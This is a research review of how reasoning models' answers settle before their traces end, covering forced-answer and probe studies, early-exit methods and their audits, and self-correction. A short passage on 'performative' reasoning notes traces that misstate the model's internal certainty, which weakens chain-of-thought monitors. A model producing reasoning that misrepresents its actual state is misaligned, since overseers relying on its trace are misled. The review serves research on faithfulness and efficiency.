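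The rate of turns only halves in confident traces, and if all of R1's traces were equally long, about a quarter of its turns would fall in the confident group. The counts therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The result is better evidence that doubt raises the chance of a "wait" than that a "wait" indicates doubt.

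The timing of reconsiderations is even less clear. The team looked for them within ten steps of a shift of 20% or more in the probe's top probability. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the pattern changed substantially with other windows and thresholds. A reader therefore can't infer from a single "wait" when the model changed its answer internally.

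In some cases the text and the probe's prediction do change together. On a question about Python, R1's text first pointed to the answer that is correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to about 90%. At step 38, the text identified the version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched answers. A researcher who took 90% confidence as proof that R1 had finished would have recorded the wrong answer.

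### How much text comes after the settling point

Boppana and colleagues propose ending a trace once the probe is confident enough. They report in the abstract that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for R1, stopping rules that keep 97% of the original accuracy save 68% and 50%, respectively. Both sets of figures imply that a large part of these traces came after the answer was already predictable. Three other groups have measured that part more directly.

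Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. They recorded $p_i$, the highest probability that the model gave to any answer after sentence i, and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest single-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence then stayed high. The model moved from no firm answer to its final answer in roughly one sentence. Every trace has a largest rise by definition, so the finding is how sharp that rise was.

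Depending on the questions, the boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b and after only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model from Google. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and these easy cases dominate on MMLU-Redux. They also kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so their results don't show how models settle on wrong answers.

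Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the last switch in the answer. Forced answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back. On numeric questions, Qwen3-4B switched an average of 7.2 times per trace, but only 1.6 times when counting only answers that held for several sentences. Across four kinds of task, the answer changed in 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last switch.

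Those averages combine tasks with very different results. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool from a list, its forced answer never changed in 97.7% of cases. The share was 58.6% on multiple-choice questions and 19.4% on numeric ones. The 760-token average also appears to leave out traces in which the answer never changed. Otherwise, the share of text after the settling point would be close to 100% for tool selection, but the paper reports 41%. If so, the tool-selection part of the average rests on only a dozen or so traces out of a thousand.

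In the largest measurement, *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer every 2,048 tokens in traces of up to 32,000 tokens. On 1,276 hard problems, the average trace had 7,379 tokens before the answer settled and 8,677 (54%) after. On 2,275 other problems, 64% of the tokens came after the answer settled. In half of all traces, the answer settled within the first 36% of the reasoning.

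| Study | Model | Questions | Share of tokens after the answer settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Multiple choice | 36% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Numeric answers | 43% |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics, logic and science | 32–57% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | Mathematics, logic and science | 77–87% |
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | Hard set | 54% |
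| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | Mixed set | 64% |

Lorup describes the coarse intervals as conservative, because an answer may settle up to 2,048 tokens before the next reading detects it, and short traces count as having no text after the settling point. The measurement can also place the settling point too early, because it misses an answer that changes and changes back between two readings. Datta and colleagues found answers flipping from one sentence to the next, which suggests that this happens, though many of those flips may be noise.

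The model also wrote its answer down much later than it could have given it, so using the written answer to date the decision will usually place it far too late. Lorup searched the traces for explicit statements, such as "the answer is" or a boxed result. Only 5% to 11% of tokens came after the first such statement that the model stuck to, compared with more than half after the settling point.

### Is the later text for show?

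These results invite a simple argument:

- An answer forced early in the trace is the same as the final answer.
- The forced answer shows what the model believed at that point.
- The text that followed didn't change the answer.
- So that text was written for show and wasn't part of the reasoning.

A model's early answer matches its final one on some tasks but not on others. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had two small Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 GSM8K problems and forced an answer after each step. After the first step, the 3-billion-parameter model could correctly answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right, and the 7-billion-parameter model only 4.1%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two and 27% after three, and reached 56% with the full reasoning. The models had to work through the calculations before they could give the correct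 answers.

Garcia's models are ordinary language models, not reasoning models, and their solutions are short. The result rules out the idea that models generally decide on an answer at the start and then invent a justification. It is consistent with a model settling on its answer halfway through a long trace, because most of the calculation may be done by then.

On multiple-choice questions, some early matches are luck. Suppose a model that hasn't worked out the answer always gives the same letter when forced. With four equally likely options, that letter will turn out to be the final answer a quarter of the time, and the trace will look as if the model had decided from the start. If x is the share of traces where it really had, the observed share without a switch is

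$$x+\frac{1-x}{4}$$

For the 58.6% that Datta and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, this gives x ≈ 45%. The correction is only a rough guide, because real models don't guess so mechanically, but it shows why numeric answers are a stricter test.

### What a forced answer measures

The claim about belief is weaker because forced answering makes the model produce an answer whether or not it has reached one. An early answer may therefore be only a placeholder.

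Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this by stopping traces from two open-weight models on competition mathematics at 46,360 points in total. At each point they separately added two differently worded prompts for the answer, leaving the problem and the trace unchanged. If the model had already settled on an answer, both prompts should usually produce it. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, and still did so 16% of the time in the final third. Over all the points, the two wordings produced right answers almost equally often, so neither was clearly worse.

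A model can repeat a forced answer many times without having settled on it. In one trace, the model answered ten forced-answer prompts in a row with 37, which was wrong, and went on to reach the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues checked 1,500 traces from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, prompting for an answer every 64 tokens. In 736 of them, the forced answers agreed for a while on a value that the model later abandoned, and 84.2% of those traces ended with the right answer. Two people also labelled 134 cases where the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value, taken from a run with a tight token limit. They judged that the model had settled on that value in only 24.6% of the cases, that it hadn't reached a conclusion in 56.7%, and that the format of the prompt had produced the answer in the rest.

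This weakens the evidence about early forced answers more than the evidence about settling points. The answer never changes after a settling point, so the measure excludes any placeholder that the model later drops, but not one that happens to be right. None of the studies of settling points reports how much later the point would come if the answer also had to stay the same when the wording changed. The 16% disagreement in the final third suggests that the shift would not be trivial.

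Interrupting a model to force an answer can also distort that answer. In two of the distilled models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the models were getting closer to their conclusions. The team suggests that forced answers depend too heavily on the calculation in progress. Lorup found that traces that end naturally tend to give better answers than traces of the same length that are forced to end.

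Once the model has written down an answer, a later forced answer may simply copy it. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with "The answer is" and a false number. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated the false number in all 200 cases, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so in 98% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 1%. When Garcia moved the false answer from the end of the reasoning to a header before the question, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%.

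Once a small model has written an answer, a long run of identical forced answers is poor evidence that it keeps reaching the same conclusion. Copying a written answer probably doesn't explain most of Lorup's result, since explicit statements of an answer came so late. But his search would have missed a candidate answer in a plain line such as "340 + 68 = 408".

Probes avoid the interruption and the copying prompt, but a probe that predicts the final answer shows only that the activations contain information about it, not that the model is using this information or has settled on an answer. The probe might pick up a mild preference for one option that the reasoning usually doesn't change. It would be stronger evidence if changing the relevant activations also changed the final answer, but *Reasoning Theater* doesn't test this. The agreement between the probe and the forced answers on MMLU-Redux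 still makes it likely that both detect something real.

### Text that leaves the answer unchanged

"The later text didn't change the answer" can mean that the answer was the same before and after, which is true by definition of any text after the settling point. It can also mean that the answer would have been the same whatever the later text contained, which doesn't follow. For example, a calculation that confirmed 408 might instead have turned up a mistake.

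Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text can affect the answer. Using gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 problems, they changed a share of the numbers in the trace by up to 5 in either direction, and then forced an answer:

| Numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the team corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, including anything that might have repaired the damage, whereas they left the earlier text intact when they corrupted the later text.

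The other 28% of answers changed even though all the reasoning up to the boundary was intact. If the model had stopped using the later text, almost none should have changed. Some of these changes could come from copying, because the later text often restates the answer, and changing numbers at random will sometimes alter that restatement. Garcia found that corrupting the last third of standard GSM8K solutions cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 after he removed the line stating the answer. Repeating Scalena and colleagues' test without altering any restatement of the answer would show whether the checks themselves have an effect.

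Even if some text has no effect on the answer, calling it "for show" implies that the model writes it for an audience. The studies don't measure that, and they define their own terms more narrowly. Boppana and colleagues define performative reasoning as a mismatch between the text and the model's internal confidence. They trace it to training that rewards right answers and gives the model little reason to be brief or to reveal its answer early. This fits the way R1's reward made every token of a successful attempt more likely, whether or not the token was needed. Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the decision without influencing it, but they warn against calling it useless. It might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and their method measures only its effect on a forced answer.

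The remaining argument is about faithfulness. When R1 wrote that it needed to recall a term while one option already had a probability above 90%, the text misrepresented how uncertain the model was. This matters to anyone who relies on a monitor to catch a model's decision as it is made, because on easy questions the monitor will catch it late. The individual statements in the trace may still have been true.

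### Is a check that confirms the answer useless?

A high rate of confirmation is to be expected when most answers are right. How much a confirmation is worth depends on how often the check also confirms wrong answers. Let a be the chance that the current answer is right, and let $c_r$ and $c_w$ be the chances that the check confirms a right and a wrong answer. After a confirmation, the chance that the answer is right is

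$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{confirmed})=\frac{a\,c_r}{a\,c_r+(1-a)\,c_w}$$

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right. If a check confirms 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, about 87% of the confirmed answers are right. If it confirms 98% of both, the figure stays at 80%, and the check uses tokens without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Many checks do seem to be weak. In Lorup's traces that ended with a wrong answer, the model produced 59% of its tokens after settling on that answer, without changing it. The share was only slightly higher in traces that ended with a right answer, at 65% and 67% on his two sets.

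Stopping as soon as an answer looks stable lowers accuracy. When Lorup ended each trace after three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard set and 2.4 on the mixed set. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 such rules, and none met the limits they had set in advance for lost accuracy and saved tokens, although an early-exit method based on the model's confidence did. A rule that required twelve agreeing answers stopped the model 216 times before it had reached its last answer. In 155 of these cases the model would have gone on to correct a mistake, and in only 16 would it have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

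An answer that stays the same to the end of a trace is also informative. Lorup accepted a trace if its final answer matched its last two forced answers, and generated more traces only if it didn't. On 2,310 problems this gave 1,979 right answers, compared with 1,967 from a single trace and 1,984 from a method that always generated at least two. It used about two thirds as many tokens as the method that always generated at least two. The differences in right answers are small, but most of the benefit of a second trace seems to come from cases where the answer in the first was still changing near the end.

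Training can remove some of the excess without a stopping rule. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct traces, plus a small share of answers that it had put together from several attempts. On 8,983 new problems, the resulting model, Concise-9B, used about two thirds as many tokens as the original and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2%. On the sets with forced answers, 86% of the reasoning tokens it saved came from after the settling point. So at a limit of 32,000 tokens, much of the original model's later text was unnecessary.

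However, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model when unfinished traces were extended to 80,000 tokens (uncertainty range 1 to 49). Most of the loss was in competition mathematics, where the original model's long traces often reached a correct answer late. The training had also shortened the reasoning before the settling point by 12%, so the loss could come from missing checks or from missing work on the solution itself.

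## What happens when reasoning is cut short from outside

A model's answer often settles well before its trace ends, so ending the trace at that point could save tokens without changing the answer. But that point is only known afterwards. A procedure that ends a trace in progress has to judge from the text so far whether the answer has settled and then get the model to give it, and it can fail at either step.

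### The parts of an early exit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, divide an early-exit method into four parts:

- a checkpoint rule S, which decides when to check
- a verifier π, which measures whether the reasoning so far is enough
- a stopping rule G, which turns the measurement into a decision
- an intervention τ, which makes the model answer, usually an inserted end-of-thinking token

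Write x for the question and $r_t$ for the trace up to token t. At each checkpoint, the method computes $\pi(x,r_t)$, and it ends the trace the first time G accepts the result. The model M then writes its response y from the question, the shortened trace and the intervention:

$$y\sim M(\,\cdot\mid x,\;r_t\circ\tau)$$

The sign ∘ means that τ directly follows $r_t$. The rule that stopped Qwen3-8B at its first written answer fits this scheme, with every sentence as a checkpoint.

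The simplest method is to stop the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe a version by Muennighoff and colleagues called budget forcing. When the trace reaches its limit, a program adds the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final Answer:". The model can then still respond, whereas an ordinary token limit would end the run.

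A fixed budget gives every question the same amount of reasoning. Yang and colleagues took traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, cut them at set points, and made the model answer from what remained. With the first 20% of the reasoning steps, the model kept 60.8% of its right answers on MATH-500 but only 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would keep about 25%. The best place to stop varied from question to question, so the team looked for a stopping rule that adapts to each trace.

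### Stopping when the model is confident

The method of Yang and colleagues, called DEER, works like this:

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait" or a similar word.
2. A program puts an opening such as "The final answer is" in place of that word, and the model completes it with a trial answer.
3. The program calculates the model's confidence in the trial answer.
4. If the confidence is above a threshold λ, the program inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its response. Otherwise the program discards the trial answer and the model continues its trace.

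The confidence is the average, over the n tokens of the trial answer, of the probability of the most likely token v at each position:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}\,p_i(v)$$

A finished line of reasoning often comes just before "Wait", so checking there makes sense, but it is risky because a correction often follows. In the 17 × 24 example, DEER would prompt the model for a trial answer right after it wrote "17 × 24 = 398" and before it corrected the 58. The model might well repeat 398 with high confidence, and DEER would then stop one line before the correction.

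On four distilled models, DEER cut the average length by 30% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from runs that would otherwise have produced no usable answer. Without early exit, the smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA-Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its runs probably had no answer readable by the scoring program. The mathematics sets are also small. The 14-billion-parameter model's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to three problems, and its 5-point loss on AMC 2023 amounts to two.

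### Stopping when uncertainty levels off

A trial answer costs several tokens each time, and for a programming task it can be very long. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a cheaper signal. At every paragraph break, a program temporarily adds the end-of-thinking token and the words "Final answer:", and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. It doesn't generate any text. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

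$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

If four tokens are equally likely, H is about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17.

EAT then checks whether H has stopped changing. It keeps a running mean m and a running variance V, which it updates after each paragraph:

$$m\leftarrow(1-\alpha)m+\alpha H,\qquad V\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V+\alpha(H-m)^2$$

With α at about 0.2, V mostly reflects the last five paragraphs. The trace ends when V falls below a threshold. This rule doesn't require H to be low, so in principle it could stop a model whose uncertainty is high but steady.

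In practice, the opposite problem was more common. On many GPQA-Diamond questions that the model couldn't solve, V never settled and EAT used the whole budget. Wang and colleagues therefore report savings on that set only for questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. These savings are for problems with short answers, and the team expects the signal to be less useful for programs, where the first token of the response reveals little about whether the code will work.

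A second model can also compute H. The team had a four-billion-parameter Qwen model do this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and saved at least a minute on each of three AIME problems. This only works if the reasoning model returns its full trace, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### Predicting that the answer has arrived

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a small network to recognise when to stop reasoning. They collected finished traces on mathematics, science and programming problems. Another reasoning model identified the final answer in each response and found where it first appeared in the trace. They labelled every token before this point 0 and every token from there on 1, whether or not the answer was correct.

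The predictor is a copy of the main model's last layer with a small output stage added. It reads the model's activations and predicts the label at every token. When most of its last ten predictions are 1, a program inserts the end-of-thinking token. Traces became 14% to 55% shorter on average, depending on the test. For Qwen3-8B, the average time per MATH-500 problem fell from 33 to 14 seconds.

The training labels depend on how each trace ended, which isn't known during a live run. In the 17 × 24 example, the label stays at 0 when the model writes 398 and changes to 1 at 408. To match these labels, the predictor has to distinguish an answer the model will keep from one it will drop, so it needs some sign in the activations that a correction is coming. Such signs may differ between subjects. When Nagle and colleagues trained a predictor only on programming problems and used it on GPQA, accuracy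 rose slightly, but the traces were only 4% shorter.

### An audit of ten methods

Researchers usually test their own early-exit method on models they chose themselves, which makes the savings hard to compare across papers. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten methods on five open-weight models and eight benchmarks. For each question, they recorded one full trace and ran every method on it, so no method could do better by receiving a better trace. They also included the tokens spent on trial answers in each method's token count.

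The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics and science tests. EntroCut uses a measure based on entropy, as does EAT, which the audit didn't include. PUMA combines trial answers with information from the preceding reasoning.

| Model | Full trace | DEER | EntroCut | PUMA | TERMINATOR | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 56.4% | 30.2% | 29.7% |
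| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 45.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 65.1% | 57.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 78.4% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 28.6% | 29.7% |

All four methods lowered accuracy in every model. DEER lowered it by between 1.7 and 11.6 points, although its own paper had reported an increase in average accuracy. The audit used newer models and allowed traces of up to 32,000 tokens, so fewer runs were truncated and early exit had fewer chances to improve the result. One method, Statistical Early Exit, kept the accuracy of the full trace but saved very little.

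TERMINATOR's scores should be read with more caution, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on mathematics problems alone and seem to have marked the exit points differently. The poor results therefore show how much a trained predictor depends on its training data, but they don't refute the original figures.

The damage was often worse outside mathematics and science. On programming problems, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 44.5%. On two tests of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored lower with DEER (46.5%) than with no reasoning (52.4%) or its full trace (56.9%). There were exceptions, such as R1-Qwen3-8B, which scored 56.5% with DEER and 54.0% with its full trace on the same tests.

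Most methods failed mainly by stopping too early. With DEER, a premature stop means that the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, since DEER doesn't stop otherwise. Repeated checking adds to this risk. If the model isn't ready, and each check has a probability f of wrongly approving an answer, the chance of a premature stop within k checks is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If each check has a 2% chance of stopping on a wrong answer, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 independent checks is about 33%. Real checks on the same trace aren't independent, so the figure will differ, but a hard question with a long trace gives the method more chances to stop on a wrong answer.

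The audit also compares each method with an ideal that picks, in hindsight, the smallest tested budget that gives a right answer. With this ideal, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on mathematics and science rose from 82.4% to 89.4%. Part of the improvement is luck, because a question counts as correct if any of several attempts gives the right answer. Two independent guesses at a true-or-false question include a right one 75% of the time. On the two factual tests, one of which has only two possible answers per question, R1-Qwen3-8B scored 73.0% with the ideal and 54.0% with the full trace.

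To combine accuracy and cost in one score, Nguyen and colleagues use a measure that is approximately

$$\frac{a-a_0}{a_H-a_0}\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{c_H}{c}\right)$$

Here a is the method's accuracy and c is the number of tokens it uses, $a_0$ is the accuracy without reasoning, and $a_H$ and $c_H$ are the corresponding values for the hindsight ideal. On gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381 and Statistical Early Exit scored 0.191, even though DEER lost five points of accuracy and Statistical Early Exit lost none. Someone who can't accept more errors should look at accuracy and token use separately.

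Early stopping can also leave a correct answer less well supported by its trace. The team had a DeepSeek model judge, on a scale from 10 to 100, how well the retained trace justified the final answer. For correct GPQA-Diamond answers from gpt-oss-20b, the average was 85.2 with full traces and 18.9 points lower with DEER. The judge may be unreliable, and many full traces also scored badly. Still, an early exit makes it harder for a reader to check an answer by following the working, even when the answer's grade is unchanged.

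### Reasoning that continues in the response

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that models often keep reasoning after a program signals them to stop, although all of the above assumes that they stop. They tested DEER and Dynasor, which prompts the model for an answer at regular intervals and stops the reasoning when the answers agree. In some runs, the model kept reasoning after the inserted end-of-thinking token, later wrote the token itself, and only then gave a normal response.

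With DEER, the second token appeared in 16.3% of runs from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and 33.9% of runs from QwQ-32B, but in fewer than 3% of runs from Qwen3-14B and the smallest distilled model. It never appeared when a model had ended its trace naturally.

The text before the second token looked like ordinary reasoning. The word "Wait" appeared almost only in this text, and the model often wrote a boxed answer just before the second token, as it does at the end of a full trace. The model tended to add back more reasoning when the exit had removed more. For the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the second token was rare when the exit removed less than 20% of the trace, and appeared in about 40% of runs when the exit removed over 90%. Across 168 such runs, the correlation between the number of tokens removed from the trace and the number written before the second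 token was 0.67.

A report that counts only the tokens in the trace therefore overstates the saving. Adding the average lengths of trace and response in this experiment gives the following:

| Model | Method | Trace shortened by | Trace and response together | Accuracy, full trace → early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | DEER | 22% | 4% | 76.9% → 73.3% |
| R1-distilled, 14 billion | Dynasor | 45% | 14% | 76.9% → 74.0% |
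| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 32% | 26% | 83.5% → 82.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dynasor | 64% | 40% | 83.5% → 73.3% |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 44% | 9% | 83.1% → 83.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Dynasor | 57% | 25% | 83.1% → 84.2% |

These totals don't include the tokens for the trial answers, so the real savings were smaller still. Dynasor also made Qwen3-14B's responses more than twice as long, although the model rarely wrote a second token. A model can evidently move some of its reasoning into the response without a sign that the trace has resumed.

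An inserted end-of-thinking token may fail to stop the reasoning because it appears in an unfamiliar place. In a natural trace, the token usually follows a stated answer. An early exit can put it in the middle of a calculation. What the model writes next also depends on the thousands of other tokens in its context, and an unfinished calculation makes more calculation likely.

Koh and colleagues tested whether the model gives the token too little weight. When a language model writes a token, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, which determine how much each one influences the result. The weights come from scores, and the team added a constant α to the score of the inserted token throughout the response:

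$$\tilde{s}=s+\alpha$$

Adding α to the token's logit multiplies its weight relative to any other token by $e^{\alpha}$, which is about 7 for α = 2 and 55 for α = 4. With α = 4 and DEER, the share of the 14-billion-parameter model's runs in which the token appeared a second time fell from 16.3% to 3.8%. The average response shrank from 1,252 to 667 tokens, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%.

The effect depended on which token received the extra weight. Boosting the token just before the inserted one made the problem worse, and boosting the marker that opens the trace had no clear effect. This is good evidence that attention to the inserted token influences whether the model stops, but weaker evidence that too little attention caused the original failure, because a strong enough boost might work whatever the cause. For QwQ-32B, the remedy reduced the share only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That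 model wrote a second token in 60.3% of runs even when the researchers skipped the reasoning entirely, which suggests that it learned the behavior in training.

Simpler remedies worked about as well. With the 14-billion-parameter model, preceding the inserted token with a phrase that announces the answer reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote the token again to 0.1%, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Inserting the token twice reduced that share to 4.4%. When the team instead prevented the model from writing the token again, the model kept reasoning without its usual way of ending, responses grew to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

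Nguyen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in newer models. They searched responses for thinking markers and words such as "wait" and "actually". Nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's responses contained one after a very early exit, compared with almost none of gpt-oss-20b's. The search will have caught some ordinary uses of "actually", but those matches can't explain such a large difference between the models.

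### Training a model to accept the cut

NVIDIA (2025) ran into both problems with Nemotron Nano 2, an open-weight reasoning model that lets users limit the number of thinking tokens. When the trace reaches the limit, a program waits for the next line break before inserting the closing marker, so that the model can finish its sentence. If no line break comes within 500 tokens, the program inserts the marker anyway.

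At first, NVIDIA's model compensated for a short reasoning trace by writing a longer response. With small reasoning budgets, it also often wrote a second closing marker. NVIDIA then added examples with deliberately shortened traces, about 5% of the post-training data, and both problems disappeared in the company's tests.

This fits the idea that the marker fails because it appears in an unfamiliar position, since the training made that position familiar. It also gives developers who can train their own model a practical solution. But a model that stops on command may not be ready to answer. Training can teach it to write a short, tidy response after an unfinished trace, which may make it harder for a user to notice that the reasoning was incomplete.

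### What answers from unfinished traces are worth

Some results suggest that an unfinished trace is worse than none. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens four commercial or open-weight models used on mathematics problems without a limit, then allowed them only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that amount. On AIME problems with the 10% limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67% when told to answer without reasoning and 17% with a truncated trace. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% without reasoning and 17% with a truncated trace at the 50% limit. Grok 4.1 was the exception, scoring 83% at the 10% limit.

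Su and colleagues suggest that a broken-off chain of reasoning misleads the model. For example, the model might wrongly complete a quantity that was half-computed when the trace was cut. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they don't report whether they asked for an answer after cutting a trace. If they didn't, many truncated runs would have had no answer, which would be enough to produce the pattern, as it was for Qwen3-8B under a tight limit.

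The comparison scores are also surprisingly high. DeepSeek-R1 could solve almost no AIME problems without its trace, whereas Gemini supposedly solved two thirds. Newer models may be better at answering directly, but Su and colleagues used a prompt to forbid reasoning, which may not have prevented all of it.

When researchers made the model answer, unfinished traces were usually much better than none. In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% without reasoning, 73.3% with DEER and 76.9% with its full trace. DEER chose its stopping points, so an arbitrary deadline would probably do worse. But even TERMINATOR's poorly chosen exits in the audit mostly beat direct answers on mathematics and science, though sometimes only narrowly. A partial trace can mislead a model, as the experiments with planted errors showed, but there is little evidence that it does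 so merely because it is unfinished.

For a user with a deadline, how the model is made to answer matters as much as how much it reasons. If the limit applies only to the reasoning trace and tokens are reserved for the response, the user at least gets an answer, although it may be an early guess written as confidently as a finished solution.

### What a successful exit shows about the removed text

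A model that answers correctly after an early exit did not need the specific text that the exit removed, but its response may contain new reasoning that served the same purpose. Koh and colleagues examined the 99 MATH-500 runs in which the 14-billion-parameter model had resumed its reasoning after a DEER exit. It got 91 of them right. When they increased attention to the inserted token, so that the model mostly stopped as intended, it got 79 right. The same change slightly raised accuracy in the other 401 runs, so the loss in the 99 runs probably came from cutting off useful reasoning.

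Equal average accuracy is weak evidence too, because stopping early can make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. In their first experiment on AIME 2024, Yang and colleagues found a few problems that the model answered correctly only when they cut its trace short.

A right answer at the exit also doesn't show that the model could safely stop there in general. To test this, a researcher could have the model continue from the exit point several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers. If nearly all the continuations end with the exit answer, further reasoning from that point rarely changes the answer. If a quarter of them end differently, the answer was still unsettled, even though the single recorded trace didn't show it. The audit by Nguyen and colleagues did part of this by sampling eight answers at each of many random exit points. But those answers all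 came from the same recorded traces, so they show how the answer varied along one path, not where other paths would have led.

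## What counts as self-correction and what sets it off

Ending a trace early does the most harm when the removed text would have corrected a mistake. Traces contain many phrases that sound like corrections, but most of them change nothing, so researchers need a stricter test than wording.

### Four conditions

Self-correction in a trace requires four things:

1. The model made an error earlier in the trace.
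2. It notices the error without outside help.
3. It replaces the error with something correct.
4. It carries the replacement through to everything that depended on the error.

The original 17 × 24 trace meets all four, because the model went back to its 58, replaced it with 68 and added up again. Small changes to the trace make it fail:

| Text in the trace | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "340 + 68 = 408. Wait, let me check. Yes, 408." | There was no error |
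| "408. Alternatively, 24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = 408." | There was no error, and only the method changed |
| "17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the answer is 408." | The model didn't notice its two slips, which cancel out |
| "398. Or maybe 408. I'll say 408." | The model switched without finding anything wrong |
| "Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. So the answer is 398." | The model didn't carry the new number through |

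On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time. Repair rates calculated from first and final answers include these lucky switches, which is a problem here but hardly matters when the answer is a number.

Noticing is the hardest condition to establish, because researchers usually have only the text. It is reasonable evidence that the model noticed an error if it names the faulty step, or recalculates it and gets a different number. If the error disappears without comment, a reader can't tell whether the model detected it internally.

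### Why counting "wait" overstates correction

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues counted words of doubt in LIMO-v2, a set of 800 reasoning traces that developers use for training. "Wait" alone appears 77 times per trace on average, but a typical trace is unlikely to contain 77 repaired mistakes.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in mathematics traces from four open-weight models. Often about a third or more of the steps were reflective, meaning that the model commented on its own reasoning. The team divided these into rethinks, in which the model considers another approach, and rechecks, in which it tests a result it already has. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks.

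About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. A person also labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found 518 rethinks, 428 rechecks that changed nothing and 54 that corrected an error. GPT-5 gave the same label as the person in 88.7% of cases, so the labelling seems fairly reliable. These recheck results extend the finding that models mostly repeat their first answer, because they also cover checks of intermediate results.

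But the 85–95% doesn't mean that this share of checks was unnecessary. Under the labelling instructions, a recheck that misses a real error counts as confirmatory too. If e is the share of rechecked results that are wrong, and r is the share of those that the model repairs, then

$$\text{share of corrective rechecks}=e\times r$$

A self-correction share of 10% could mean that 10% of the results were wrong and the model corrected them all, or that 40% were wrong and it corrected a quarter of them. The labels don't distinguish between these cases, even though the first model checks too much and the second checks badly.

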